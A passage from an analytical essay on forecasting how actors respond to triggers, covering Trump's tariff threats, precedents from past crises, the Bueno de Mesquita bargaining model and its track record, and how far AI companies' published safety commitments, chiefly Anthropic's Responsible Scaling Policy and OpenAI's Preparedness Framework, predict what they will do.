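A larger count exists for President Trump's habit of threatening tariffs and then retreating. The *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong coined the slogan "Trump Always Chickens Out", or Taco, for the trading pattern in which investors sell when Trump makes a threat and buy back when he retreats. In January 2026 Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations since the November 2024 election. Trump had followed through on about a quarter and had either withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), which carried the results.

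This rules out the word "always". If Trump carried out 12 of the 49 threats, the same calculation as before gives an interval of about 15 to 38% for the rate at which he follows through. The data fit the weaker slogan "Trump usually doesn't do all of what he threatened" well. They don't clearly support "Trump usually backs down", because withdrawn threats make up at most 43% of the total, and some of that 43% were only pending. A fixed window would have separated week-old threats from abandoned ones, which should never share a category.

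Gorton-Caratelli and Kennedy found that Trump tends to walk back the most attention-grabbing threats, those that would sharply raise the overall US tariff rate or endanger the truce with China. The average of one quarter is therefore probably too high for a drastic threat and too low for a modest one.

As a reaction function, though, the slogan means that a fall in the markets triggers a retreat, not just that threats often lapse. Testing that requires comparing threats that were followed by a market fall with threats that were not, which the Bloomberg count, as reported, does not do.

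Andrew Capistrano, a researcher in Tokyo, argues in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Donald Trump, 'The Art of the Deal' and the 'TACO' myth* (2026) that the slogan mistakes bargaining for retreat because it treats Trump's opening bid as the real policy. After markets fell in April 2025, Trump paused the sweeping tariffs he had just announced, but he kept a 10% tariff on nearly everyone, and the trade deals that followed left overall tariffs higher than before. He threatened India with a 50% tariff and settled for 18%. Capistrano also thinks that the bond market mattered more than share prices in April 2025, and that China's hold on rare earths was what moved Trump in their dispute.

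The objection is a good one, and it concerns how outcomes are coded. India's 18% tariff is a climbdown from what Trump threatened, but it may be a gain over the tariff before the dispute began. The bargaining account also has a weakness, because its defenders can describe almost any outcome short of total surrender as what Trump wanted all along. Both sides could accept a claim such as "180 days after Trump threatens a country with a tariff, its exports face a higher US tariff than on the day before the threat". If that came true most of the time, Capistrano would have the stronger argument, however many of the original threats had lapsed.

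### Borrowing a record

Often the actor has no record. No group of governments has had to decide whether to sign a treaty after an AI system caused a disaster in several countries. A forecaster can then use a reference class, a set of similar cases involving other actors or dangers. In a short 2022 post, Kidd asked whether the world's responses to Covid-19 and Hiroshima are a fair guide to how governments would respond to an AI alarm, and left the question open.

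An essay on The Option Space, a blog about AI and geopolitics, compares how governments responded to past crises. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 changed American regulation but led to no treaty. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions within five months. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. SARS in 2003 led to a revision of existing health regulations. Ebola in 2014 led to no new binding agreement, and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 led only to a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 led to a treaty, but only in 2025, without the United States and without direct powers of enforcement.

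If the response is defined as "a new binding agreement within three years", two of the seven cases qualify, and the formula gives 33%. That figure is nearly worthless as a base rate. The essay uses cases that people in AI governance often cite, selected partly because they vary in how much cooperation followed. A sample selected for its mix of outcomes cannot show how common each outcome is. A sound reference class would also start from an inclusion rule, such as every industrial accident since 1950 that killed people in more than one country.

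The cases are more useful for explaining why some alarms led to treaties. The essay lists five conditions that seem to help: an institution that can already convene governments, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution. Chernobyl's fallout was traceable to one reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. After an AI disaster, people might argue for months about whether to blame the model, its operator or an attacker, and no comparable agency exists. This is a reason to go below 33%, but it doesn't determine how far below. The five conditions come from the same few cases they explain, and the essay warns against treating them as a predictive model.

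Another difficulty, raised in Kidd's post, is that an alarm can push governments towards the danger. Hiroshima showed the world what nuclear weapons could do, and several states responded by building them. If a log of AI alarms recorded only treaties, an arms race would appear in it as "no response".

Borrowed cases should count for less than the actor's own. One simple method is to give each borrowed case half weight, so that two responses in seven become one in 3.5 and the mean is 2/5.5, or 36%. The actor's own cases enter at full weight and soon outweigh the borrowed ones. Both the half weight and the choice of cases are judgements, which is why some forecasters prefer structured analogies, in which experts propose and rate the comparisons separately.

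### When the setting changes

Even a long and accurate record may not determine what an actor will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved a version of this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine an observer who can see what an AI does in one environment, and what results, and wants to predict what it will do in another. The AI uses an internal model of the world to pick the decision it expects to turn out best. In the original environment, that model is correct about the effects of every decision. The observer knows all this but cannot see the model.

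They call the AI weakly predictable in a changed setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, meaning that the decision would be suboptimal under every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure affects the outcome. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A makes all of them healthy and B makes half of them healthy. If every patient also takes a second drug that sets blood pressure to that level, the results are uncertain because nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond there. A's success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if it fails for all of them, to 100%, and B's could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct one internal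 model in which A helps 80% of patients and B helps 20%, and another in which A helps 40% and B helps 80%. Both fit the existing data perfectly, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

In this simple case, the observer can rule out B only if A's worst case beats B's best case:

P_A(healthy, z) > P_B(healthy, z) + 1 − P_B(z)

Here z is the blood pressure level that the drug imposes, P_B(z) is the share of patients who had that level under treatment B, and P(healthy, z) is the share who had that level and became healthy. With the numbers above, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out B. If 90% of patients had already been at that level, the observer could rule out B, because 0.9 is greater than 0.45 + 0.1. The more often the new circumstance appeared in the record, the more the observer can learn from the record. If the AI learns only that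 something has changed, and the observer doesn't know what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data there is.

The theorems concern AI systems that maximise a known goal. Ministries do not do that, so the theorems do not apply directly to governments, but the difficulty they describe also arises in the chip log. Three days after the American rule of November 2026, Xi Jinping hosted Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, where the two made a show of warmth and left the dispute over chips unresolved. No earlier trigger in the log fell just before such a visit. "China retaliates against major chip controls" and "China retaliates against major chip controls unless Xi is about to host the American president" therefore fit every earlier entry equally well but give different predictions for this one. The forecaster cannot choose between them by counting past responses, and needs a view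 of what Beijing stood to gain or lose by retaliating that week.

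## Deriving the response from incentives and power

An actor with little or no record still has interests, powers and internal rules, and a forecaster can study them before any trigger occurs. Suppose a country set up an AI agency last year and has had no serious incident since. The forecaster wants to know what the agency would do in the 90 days after AI agents disable a hospital's computers. (The agency is invented, and all numbers about it are illustrative.)

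### An agency with no record

The forecaster begins by listing what the agency could feasibly do, including doing nothing. Leaving an option out effectively gives it a probability of zero, so the list should include a few that look far-fetched. For each option, the forecaster finds out who inside the agency decides, who can block the decision, what the agency would gain and lose, and what legal power or physical means it would need.

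| Action | Who decides | Who can block it | Gain and cost to the agency | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | Director | Nobody | Looks attentive; costs almost nothing | Nothing |
| Investigation | Director | Nobody, though the company can stall | Shows purpose; ties up a third of the inspectors | Power to demand records, which the agency has |
| Proposed rule on testing | Board of five, by majority | The legislature, later | More authority; a year of lobbying against it | A draft and a 60-day consultation |
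| Order suspending the model | Board of five, by majority | A court, within days | Great prestige if it holds; humiliation if it fails | Proof of imminent danger, and control over every copy |

An investigation looks most likely, because the director can open one alone and would seem negligent otherwise. A suspension would require three board members to risk defeat in court, and if the model's files are already public, no order can recall the copies. The consultation leaves too little time for a binding rule to take effect, but the board could propose one. The forecaster might give a 20% chance that the agency does no more than issue a statement, a 65% chance that its most drastic step is an investigation, 12% that it is a proposed rule and 3% that it is a suspension. The forecaster does not calculate these figures from the table, but a critic who thinks 3% is too low can point to the cell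 that looks wrong.

The experts consulted should include people who know the director, because a director whose term ends in two months may want a quick headline or may prefer to leave a hard case to a successor. Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), an essay by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, recommends asking experts only for facts, not forecasts, because in his view they know many facts but have no special skill at working out what follows from them. His questions are who wants to influence the decision, what outcome each of them currently advocates, how much attention they are giving the decision, how flexible they are and how much clout they have.

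Forecasts based only on motive include acts that the actor cannot carry out. An agency may badly want to suspend a model but lack the legal power to do it. Beijing could answer American chip rules by withholding gallium because it had both a grievance and most of the world's supply. A country with the same grievance and nothing to withhold can only protest. Forecasts based only on capacity predict far too much action, because governments have many powers they rarely use. An agency that could fine a company for late paperwork will usually give other work priority.

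### Putting numbers on power and attention

The best-known formal version of this reasoning is Bueno de Mesquita's group decision model, which he developed in the 1980s and the CIA used. It describes each party by three numbers. A party's position is the outcome it currently argues for, on a numerical scale. Its capability is the influence it would have if it tried as hard as it could. Its salience is how much it cares about the issue relative to its other concerns. Capability times salience gives the party's weight, so a party with zero capability or zero salience has no effect on the result.

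In the example, let 0 stand for no regulation and 100 for a licence before every release of a model. Three parties care about the outcome:

| Party | Position | Capability | Salience before the incident | Weight before | Salience after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Legislature | 60 | 80 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Agency | 80 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |

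The simplest prediction is the weighted mean of the positions. Before the incident, this is

(45 × 20 + 16 × 60 + 30 × 80) / (45 + 16 + 30) = 46.8

The weighted median is the position where the weights, added up from the low end of the scale, pass half the total. Half of 91 is 45.5. The company's weight of 45 falls just short, so the median is the legislature's position of 60.

The incident then triples the agency's salience to 0.9. Nobody has changed their mind or gained any power, but the agency's increased attention raises the mean to 60 and the median to 80. Incidents often matter in this way, because an agency that has wanted stricter rules for years may never have had the time to fight for them.

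The choice between mean and median can change the predicted policy a lot. Before the incident, the mean of 46.8 might correspond to voluntary testing and the median of 60 to compulsory testing. With only a few parties, a small change in one party's weight can also make the median jump. If the company's capability were 52 instead of 50, its weight would be just over half the total, and the median would fall from 60 to 20, while the mean would fall by only half a point. Nobody can measure capability that precisely, so the mean is safer here.

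A reaction function needs a probability, but the model gives a point on a scale. One way to get a probability is to decide in advance that compulsory testing corresponds to a weighted mean of 55 or more. The mean passes 55 when the agency's salience reaches about 0.6. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the incident raises salience that far, the probability of compulsory testing is also 70%, provided the other numbers are right and the weighted mean predicts the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita does something similar on a larger scale by running his models many times with slightly different inputs.

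The model does not suit every response. Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), another of his essays, states that the model requires a continuous scale and that yes-or-no choices tend to be uninteresting because they leave no room for compromise. Many important responses in AI, such as signing an order, are yes-or-no choices. The model also assumes that each party likes an outcome less the further it is from that party's favourite. A large company might break this assumption by preferring either no rules or a licensing system so costly that it keeps out smaller rivals, and disliking everything in between.

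### Rounds of challenge and concession

In the full model, the weighted median is only the starting point for several rounds of bargaining. Bueno de Mesquita never published the code, which belongs to his former firm. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011) reconstructs the procedure from three decades of his papers.

In each round, every party considers whether to challenge every other party to adopt its position. The rival resists with a probability equal to its salience, and otherwise gives in. If it resists, the challenger's chance of winning is its side's share of the total force. Each party backs the side closer to its own position, with a force equal to its weight times the difference between its distances from the two sides. In the company's dispute with the agency before the incident, the company has a force of 45 × 60 = 2,700 and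 the agency 30 × 60 = 1,800. The legislature is 20 points closer to the agency than to the company, so it adds 16 × 20 = 320 to the agency's side. The company's chance of winning is therefore 2,700/4,820, or 56%.

If the parties are neutral about risk, and a rival left alone stays where it is, the expected gain from a challenge simplifies to

E = 2d[1 − 2s(1 − P)]

where d is the distance between the two positions as a share of the range from the lowest position to the highest, s is the rival's salience and P is the challenger's chance of winning. A challenge is worthwhile when s(1 − P), the chance that the rival resists and wins, is below one half.

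Two parties clash if both expect to gain, and nothing happens if neither does. If one expects to gain and the other expects to lose, the one expecting to lose concedes. It moves part of the way to the other's position if its expected loss is smaller than the other's expected gain, and all the way if the loss is larger. A partial concession equals the distance between their positions times the ratio of the loss to the gain. A party with several offers takes the one its proposer can best enforce, and if they are equally enforceable, the one that requires it to move least. Everyone then starts the next round from their new positions.

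Before the incident, E is 1.47 for the company and −0.02 for the agency, so the agency concedes less than one point. Afterwards, the company's chance of winning falls to 32%, and E is −0.45 for the company and 0.85 for the agency. The company would now concede about 32 of the 60 points between them and move to roughly 52, unless it preferred an offer from the legislature. The full model also estimates each party's appetite for risk from how much its rivals stand to gain by challenging it, and then recalculates everything.

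The results depend heavily on Q, the probability that an unchallenged rival keeps its position. Bueno de Mesquita's papers have used both 1 and 0.5, and the figures above assume 1. With 0.5, the agency would respond to the company's pre-incident challenge by conceding all 60 points instead of less than one. Scholz and colleagues saw the same kind of jump in real data and objected that an arbitrary number should not matter so much.

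Scholz and colleagues tested their reconstruction of Bueno de Mesquita's model on data from a 1994 study of when European countries would apply emission standards to medium-sized cars. The countries wanted delays of 4, 7 or 10 years. Bueno de Mesquita's published prediction was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on, and the actual delay was 8.83. The weighted mean of the starting positions is 7.4, so the bargaining rounds appear to have helped. The reconstruction gave 8.4 after one round, 9.9 for the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. It never settled, so the prediction depends on when the analyst stops. When Scholz and colleagues applied the same procedure to an example from 1997, their results were very different from the published ones. They may have misread a step, but if three defence scientists could not reproduce the example from the published papers, other forecasters will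 also struggle to check the model.

### What 90% meant at the CIA

The model owes much of its reputation to Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used and evaluated it at the agency. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) reports that evaluators found it accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. A magazine profile excerpted in the forum post *The New Nostradamus* quotes Feder as saying that the CIA tested it on "scores of issues", with forecasts made before the events. Perhaps the 1,700 cases include years of routine use.

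Feder distinguished between hitting the target, meaning that a forecast was roughly right, and hitting the bull's eye. The model hit the target about 90% of the time, but the forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out that the analysts who supplied its inputs did too. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more important comparison. The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time and the analysts half as often, and when the two disagreed, the model was right.

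That is a better argument for the model than the 90% figure. But Bueno de Mesquita himself says that most of the reported assessments do not make clear how they measured accuracy. It is hard to judge how impressive 60% is without knowing how close a forecast had to be to count as a bull's eye. Feder also said that the analysts' forecasts were vague even when they were right, so some of the gap may exist because the model had to give a definite answer and the analysts did not.

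One of Bueno de Mesquita's later forecasts, based on a different theory, shows how much the definition matters. In May 2010 he told an investment group that the Mubarak regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell in February 2011, but the army took over, and the Brotherhood's candidate became president only in June 2012. Most people would say that the forecast hit the target, but whether it hit the bull's eye depends on a scoring rule that somebody should have written down when he made it.

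The psychologist Philip Tetlock called for independent scoring of forecasters in a 2009 review of Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game*. The review, *Reading tarot on K Street*, objected that a 90% success rate is no achievement for someone predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. Beating individual experts is also easy, and averaging their opinions is often enough to do it. Tetlock had collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts and found the average expert only slightly more accurate than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

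Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answered the point about Phoenix by listing a sample of the questions. They included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed and whether a wage dispute could bring down the Italian government. These were plainly not easy, but a sample cannot show how often "nothing will change" would have been right across all the questions. The CIA has kept the years of the forecasts secret, which makes this harder to check.

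To address false alarms, he tested a newer model that used only data from 1980 to predict whether each of 98 countries would be more democratic, less democratic or unchanged by 2008. It was wrong about whether change would occur in 8 countries, whereas predicting change everywhere would have been wrong in 26. In a year-by-year comparison of democracy scores, assuming no change since 1980 gave a smaller average error than the model in the first decade, but a larger one after that. The test is less convincing than a real forecast because he ran it around 2010, when the end of the Cold War and each country's outcome were already known.

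### A simple average is hard to beat

Tetlock's point about averaging is the most serious of these objections, and Bueno de Mesquita tested it on decisions by the European Union. The newer model adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly a party prefers holding firm to reaching a deal. It also replaces the old bargaining procedure with one in which parties are unsure how tough their rivals are and look for an equilibrium.

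He had estimates of resolve for only nine issues. For another 162, he set everyone's resolve at the middle of the scale. Among these were 37 on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, and he expected harder bargaining there. The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale, with equal capability for all members:

| Method | 9 issues with full data | 37 issues with no fallback | All 162 issues |
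|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Older model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Weighted mean of starting positions | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median of starting positions | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |

The older model, with the 90% record, does worse than the weighted mean in every column. In an earlier comparison, the political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted mean predicted EU decisions at least as well as any of the complex models.

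The newer model is more promising. It is clearly more accurate than the mean on the nine issues with full data, though that is a small sample. On all 162 issues the two are about equally accurate, and the result depends on how the analyst measures power. With the weights that earlier researchers used, which give some members more power than others under majority voting, the newer model's average error is 25.8, compared with 23.7 for the mean. A rival bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 on the same issues. All these tests used decisions whose outcomes were already known.

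Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is a poor setting for his models because its members deal with each other constantly and trade favours, whereas he designed the models for contests in which parties can threaten each other. This is plausible and consistent with the results for the 37 issues. But regulators and the companies they supervise also deal with each other for years, and legislators trade votes on AI for votes on other things. For ordinary disputes over AI rules, forecasters should therefore start with the weighted mean and add rounds of bargaining only if they have a specific reason to expect coercion.

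An open contest would be better evidence than either the CIA's record or the EU tests. The economist Robin Hanson complained in 2011 that Bueno de Mesquita had not entered one. Bueno de Mesquita replied that his method had won a US defence agency's 2003 contest, which tested about six quantitative approaches on the same questions about al Qaeda's tactics and targets. Hanson welcomed this in Cato Unbound but said the contest had probably not included the eclectic forecasters who did best in Tetlock's study. The broader evidence on game theory is mixed. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) found that game theorists' forecasts were more accurate than unaided judgement but less accurate than role-play.

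### Motives inferred from the act

Incentives can explain any response if the forecaster chooses them after seeing it. Suppose the hospital's computers go down and the AI agency opens no investigation. A forecaster who had predicted one can say that the director must have cared more about good relations with industry than anyone realised. If the director had opened one, the same forecaster would have said that the director wanted to look tough. The only evidence for the motive is the act it is supposed to explain, so no act could count against it.

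Broad motives are especially likely to fit opposite outcomes. In the profile excerpted in *The New Nostradamus*, Bueno de Mesquita begins an analysis of North Korea from the premise that Kim Jong Il cared most about his political survival. That premise could explain why Kim would keep his nuclear weapons, since they deterred an American attack, but it could equally explain why he would trade them for a guarantee of his safety. It becomes testable only when someone specifies which guarantee he would accept, and by when.

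An analyst can fit even a formal model to a known outcome. By choosing the saliences after the event, they could make the weighted mean in the example almost any value between 20 and 80.

Forecasters can infer an actor's preferences from its behaviour, as long as they use those preferences to predict something else. The agency's budget requests, hiring and votes on minor cases all reveal what it wants, and all predate the incident. A less obvious risk is that experts supply the inputs after they have formed a view of what will happen. An expert who expects the agency to act will probably rate its salience as high, and the model will then restate the expert's own forecast in numerical form. Feder found that the model was right when its forecasts differed from those of the analysts who supplied its inputs, which suggests that at the CIA it did more than restate their views.

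To avoid circular reasoning, the forecaster can record every position, capability and salience before the trigger. This includes how much the incident should raise the agency's salience and what signs would show the increase, such as the board holding an emergency meeting or the director moving inspectors from other cases in the first two weeks. If the agency opens an investigation without any such sign, the claim still counts as correct, but the forecaster has probably misunderstood why the agency acted and should trust the same reasoning less at the next trigger.

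## Using an actor's published commitments

A published commitment can save the forecaster from guessing at an actor's motives. It is a reaction function without the probabilities, written by the actor about itself. People who work on AI policy call such promises if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if one of its models can help an amateur build a biological weapon, it will not sell the model until it has safeguards against this.

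An actor's published commitment is evidence of what it will do, because the actor knows its own plans better than any outsider and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But the actor has reasons to sound more careful than it will be, and it can usually rewrite the commitment whenever it likes, so a forecaster has to discount the commitment.

### From a promise to a probability

A company keeps its promise only if it accepts that the trigger has occurred, still has the rule in force, and follows it. In symbols:

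P(kept) = P(recognised) × P(in force | recognised) × P(followed | recognised and in force)

Suppose a company has made the promise about biological weapons. A year from now, a university laboratory publishes evidence that the company's newest model can give an amateur this kind of help. The forecaster wants the probability that the company stops selling the model within 60 days. (The company and its probabilities are invented.)

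The company may dispute the evidence, perhaps because the laboratory's "amateurs" had biology degrees. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that the company will agree the model meets its threshold.

By then the company may also have rewritten the rule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has fundamentally rewritten its safety policy once in about 38 months. If such rewrites come at a constant rate, a rule has an e^(−12/38) ≈ 73% chance of lasting a year. The forecaster lowers this to 70%, because one rewrite is very little evidence and companies have the most reason to change a rule when it is about to restrict them.

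A company that has accepted the trigger and kept the rule might still grant itself an exception, so the forecaster puts the chance that it complies at 80%. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%.

The company might also stop selling the model for other reasons, such as a demand from ministers. If there is a 15% chance of this when the company does not keep its promise, that adds 0.66 × 0.15, or about 10 percentage points, for a total of 44%. Without the promise, the forecast would have been 15%, so the promise raises it by about 29 points.

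The discounts multiply, so a forecaster who is 90% confident at each of the three steps ends up with only 73%. The event to watch for is the company's public acceptance of the evidence. If that happens while the rule still stands, only compliance remains in doubt, and the probability of a halt rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 83%.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier ones because the steps affect each other. For example, a company that expects a trigger to require a burdensome response can change the rule before recognising that the trigger has been met.

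### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The policy's central promise, restated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

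Anthropic's promise to pause stood for 29 months, but the company changed the rules around it. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that from October 2024, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards, only more testing. A forecaster who checked only whether the promise was still there would have missed this change.

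Another change in October 2024 made Anthropic more likely to recognise that a model had reached a dangerous level. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance to show whether this had happened. After the change, it had to make a positive case that the model was far from that level. Under a rule like this, doubt about a model's level is a reason to treat the trigger as met.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Earlier that month, though, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that large numbers of people were more likely to get around the model's safeguards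 by tricking the model than by stealing it.

A 2024 forecast that Anthropic would adopt ASL-3 when the time came would have been right, although the standard was slightly weaker than the one Anthropic first promised. The promise to pause remained untested because the safeguards were ready when the model was.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations but says it cannot promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as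 a way to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent.

Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic may consider pausing even when none of its remaining promises to delay applies. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a policy page last updated on 2 December 2026.

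This policy has been revised eight times in just over three years, so any claim based on it should name the version. The forecaster can then either make "version 3.4 is still in force" a state condition or leave it out and lower the probability to allow for a rewrite, but not both, because that would count the same risk twice.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The promises to delay that survived the rewrite are in Appendix A of version 3.4, and they all depend on what other companies are doing:

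| Scenario | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until then |
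| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A "significant effort" to match it, not necessarily with a delay |

All three fall short of the specification template. None has a window, and words such as "soon" leave the timing of the trigger open. The appendix also doesn't name anyone outside the company who decides whether the evidence is clear or strong. Under the policy's general rules, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions about development and deployment, and the officer settles questions of interpretation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

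Even the term "highly capable" depends on Anthropic's own judgment, because it covers any model that the company concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was without significant help from AI, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed brings two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

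Reasonable people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

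On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the document accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the first scenario requires a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, and the filing did not identify the future models or give a date for them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether even the first half of the trigger has occurred.

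Some promised responses would be more visible than others. If Anthropic had a clear lead and delayed its next model, nobody outside would know unless the company announced it, because training schedules are secret. The delay would also tend to end on its own, because the obligation lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops while a competitor keeps going, the lead is gone in about three months.

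It should be easier to observe whether Anthropic matches competitors' safety measures, at least where companies publish their safeguards. But the trigger is hard to meet, because one competitor without a strong safety argument releases Anthropic from the promise. If five competitors are each 80% likely to have such an argument, independently of one another, the chance that all five have one is only 33%.

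For general upleveling, Anthropic commits to making an effort, which outsiders can't measure. It could fail to match a better safeguard and still have kept its word.

To score the first scenario, someone could rewrite it with a more specific trigger and response. The trigger might be a statement by Anthropic, in a risk report or a securities filing, that a named model is highly capable and that no competitor is close. The response might be that Anthropic publishes, within 30 days, either its argument that the risk is contained or an announcement that it has delayed its next model. This would still rely on Anthropic to recognise the trigger, but anyone could check whether it then published either one.

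The policy contains rules of roughly this quality, but they are about publishing documents. For example, if Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also publish a general risk report every three to six months, so the report after August's is due by February 2027. A forecaster can score predictions about these deadlines, but the results would be little help in predicting whether Anthropic would stop training a model.

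### Permission to loosen

OpenAI has a competitor clause that works in the opposite direction. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it wrote that it may adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

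The trigger is better than Anthropic's in one respect, because a product release is a public event with a date. OpenAI would still judge for itself whether the system was high-risk and whether the safeguards were comparable. The response is weaker, because a company that "may" adjust its requirements is free not to. The promise of public acknowledgement can be tested, since evidence that OpenAI had loosened its requirements for this reason without saying so would show that it had broken its commitment.

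Together, the two companies' clauses suggest that a single careless release could weaken both policies. If one developer released a dangerous system with poor safeguards, OpenAI could loosen its own requirements in response, and Anthropic would then no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. A forecaster who multiplied the probabilities of each company weakening its policy, as if they were independent, would underestimate the chance that both do.

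### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that pretraining, the first and largest stage, would move from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

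The first scenario in Appendix A of version 3.4 probably would not have predicted this decision. The threshold announcement of 10 November appears to meet one of its conditions, but the scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei's remark about a gap of a few months suggests that Anthropic had no such evidence. The press reports describe the decision as voluntary and do not mention the appendix.

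Anthropic's own plan for what it will do once it crosses the threshold is the better match. The plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks of how its models behave. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic had announced by 18 November that it had activated part of the policy. Someone who had read the plan could have predicted a push on security and alignment, but not a delay, because the plan does not include one.

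That leaves the option Anthropic reserved in version 3.1. In version 3.4, the wording is that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Both the delay and training the model on schedule are consistent with that wording, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict which would happen.

Anthropic's recent behaviour was a better guide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. In his new essay, he disclosed that Anthropic had recently held back the general release of new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and had limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both examples. The company was also under pressure. *Anthropic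 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The share sale had raised $81 billion, which may have made a delay easier to afford, although motives like this are easy to suggest after the event.

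Outsiders have only Amodei's word that training would otherwise have begun in November. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now have what Anthropic calls employee-like access and might be able to confirm his claim.

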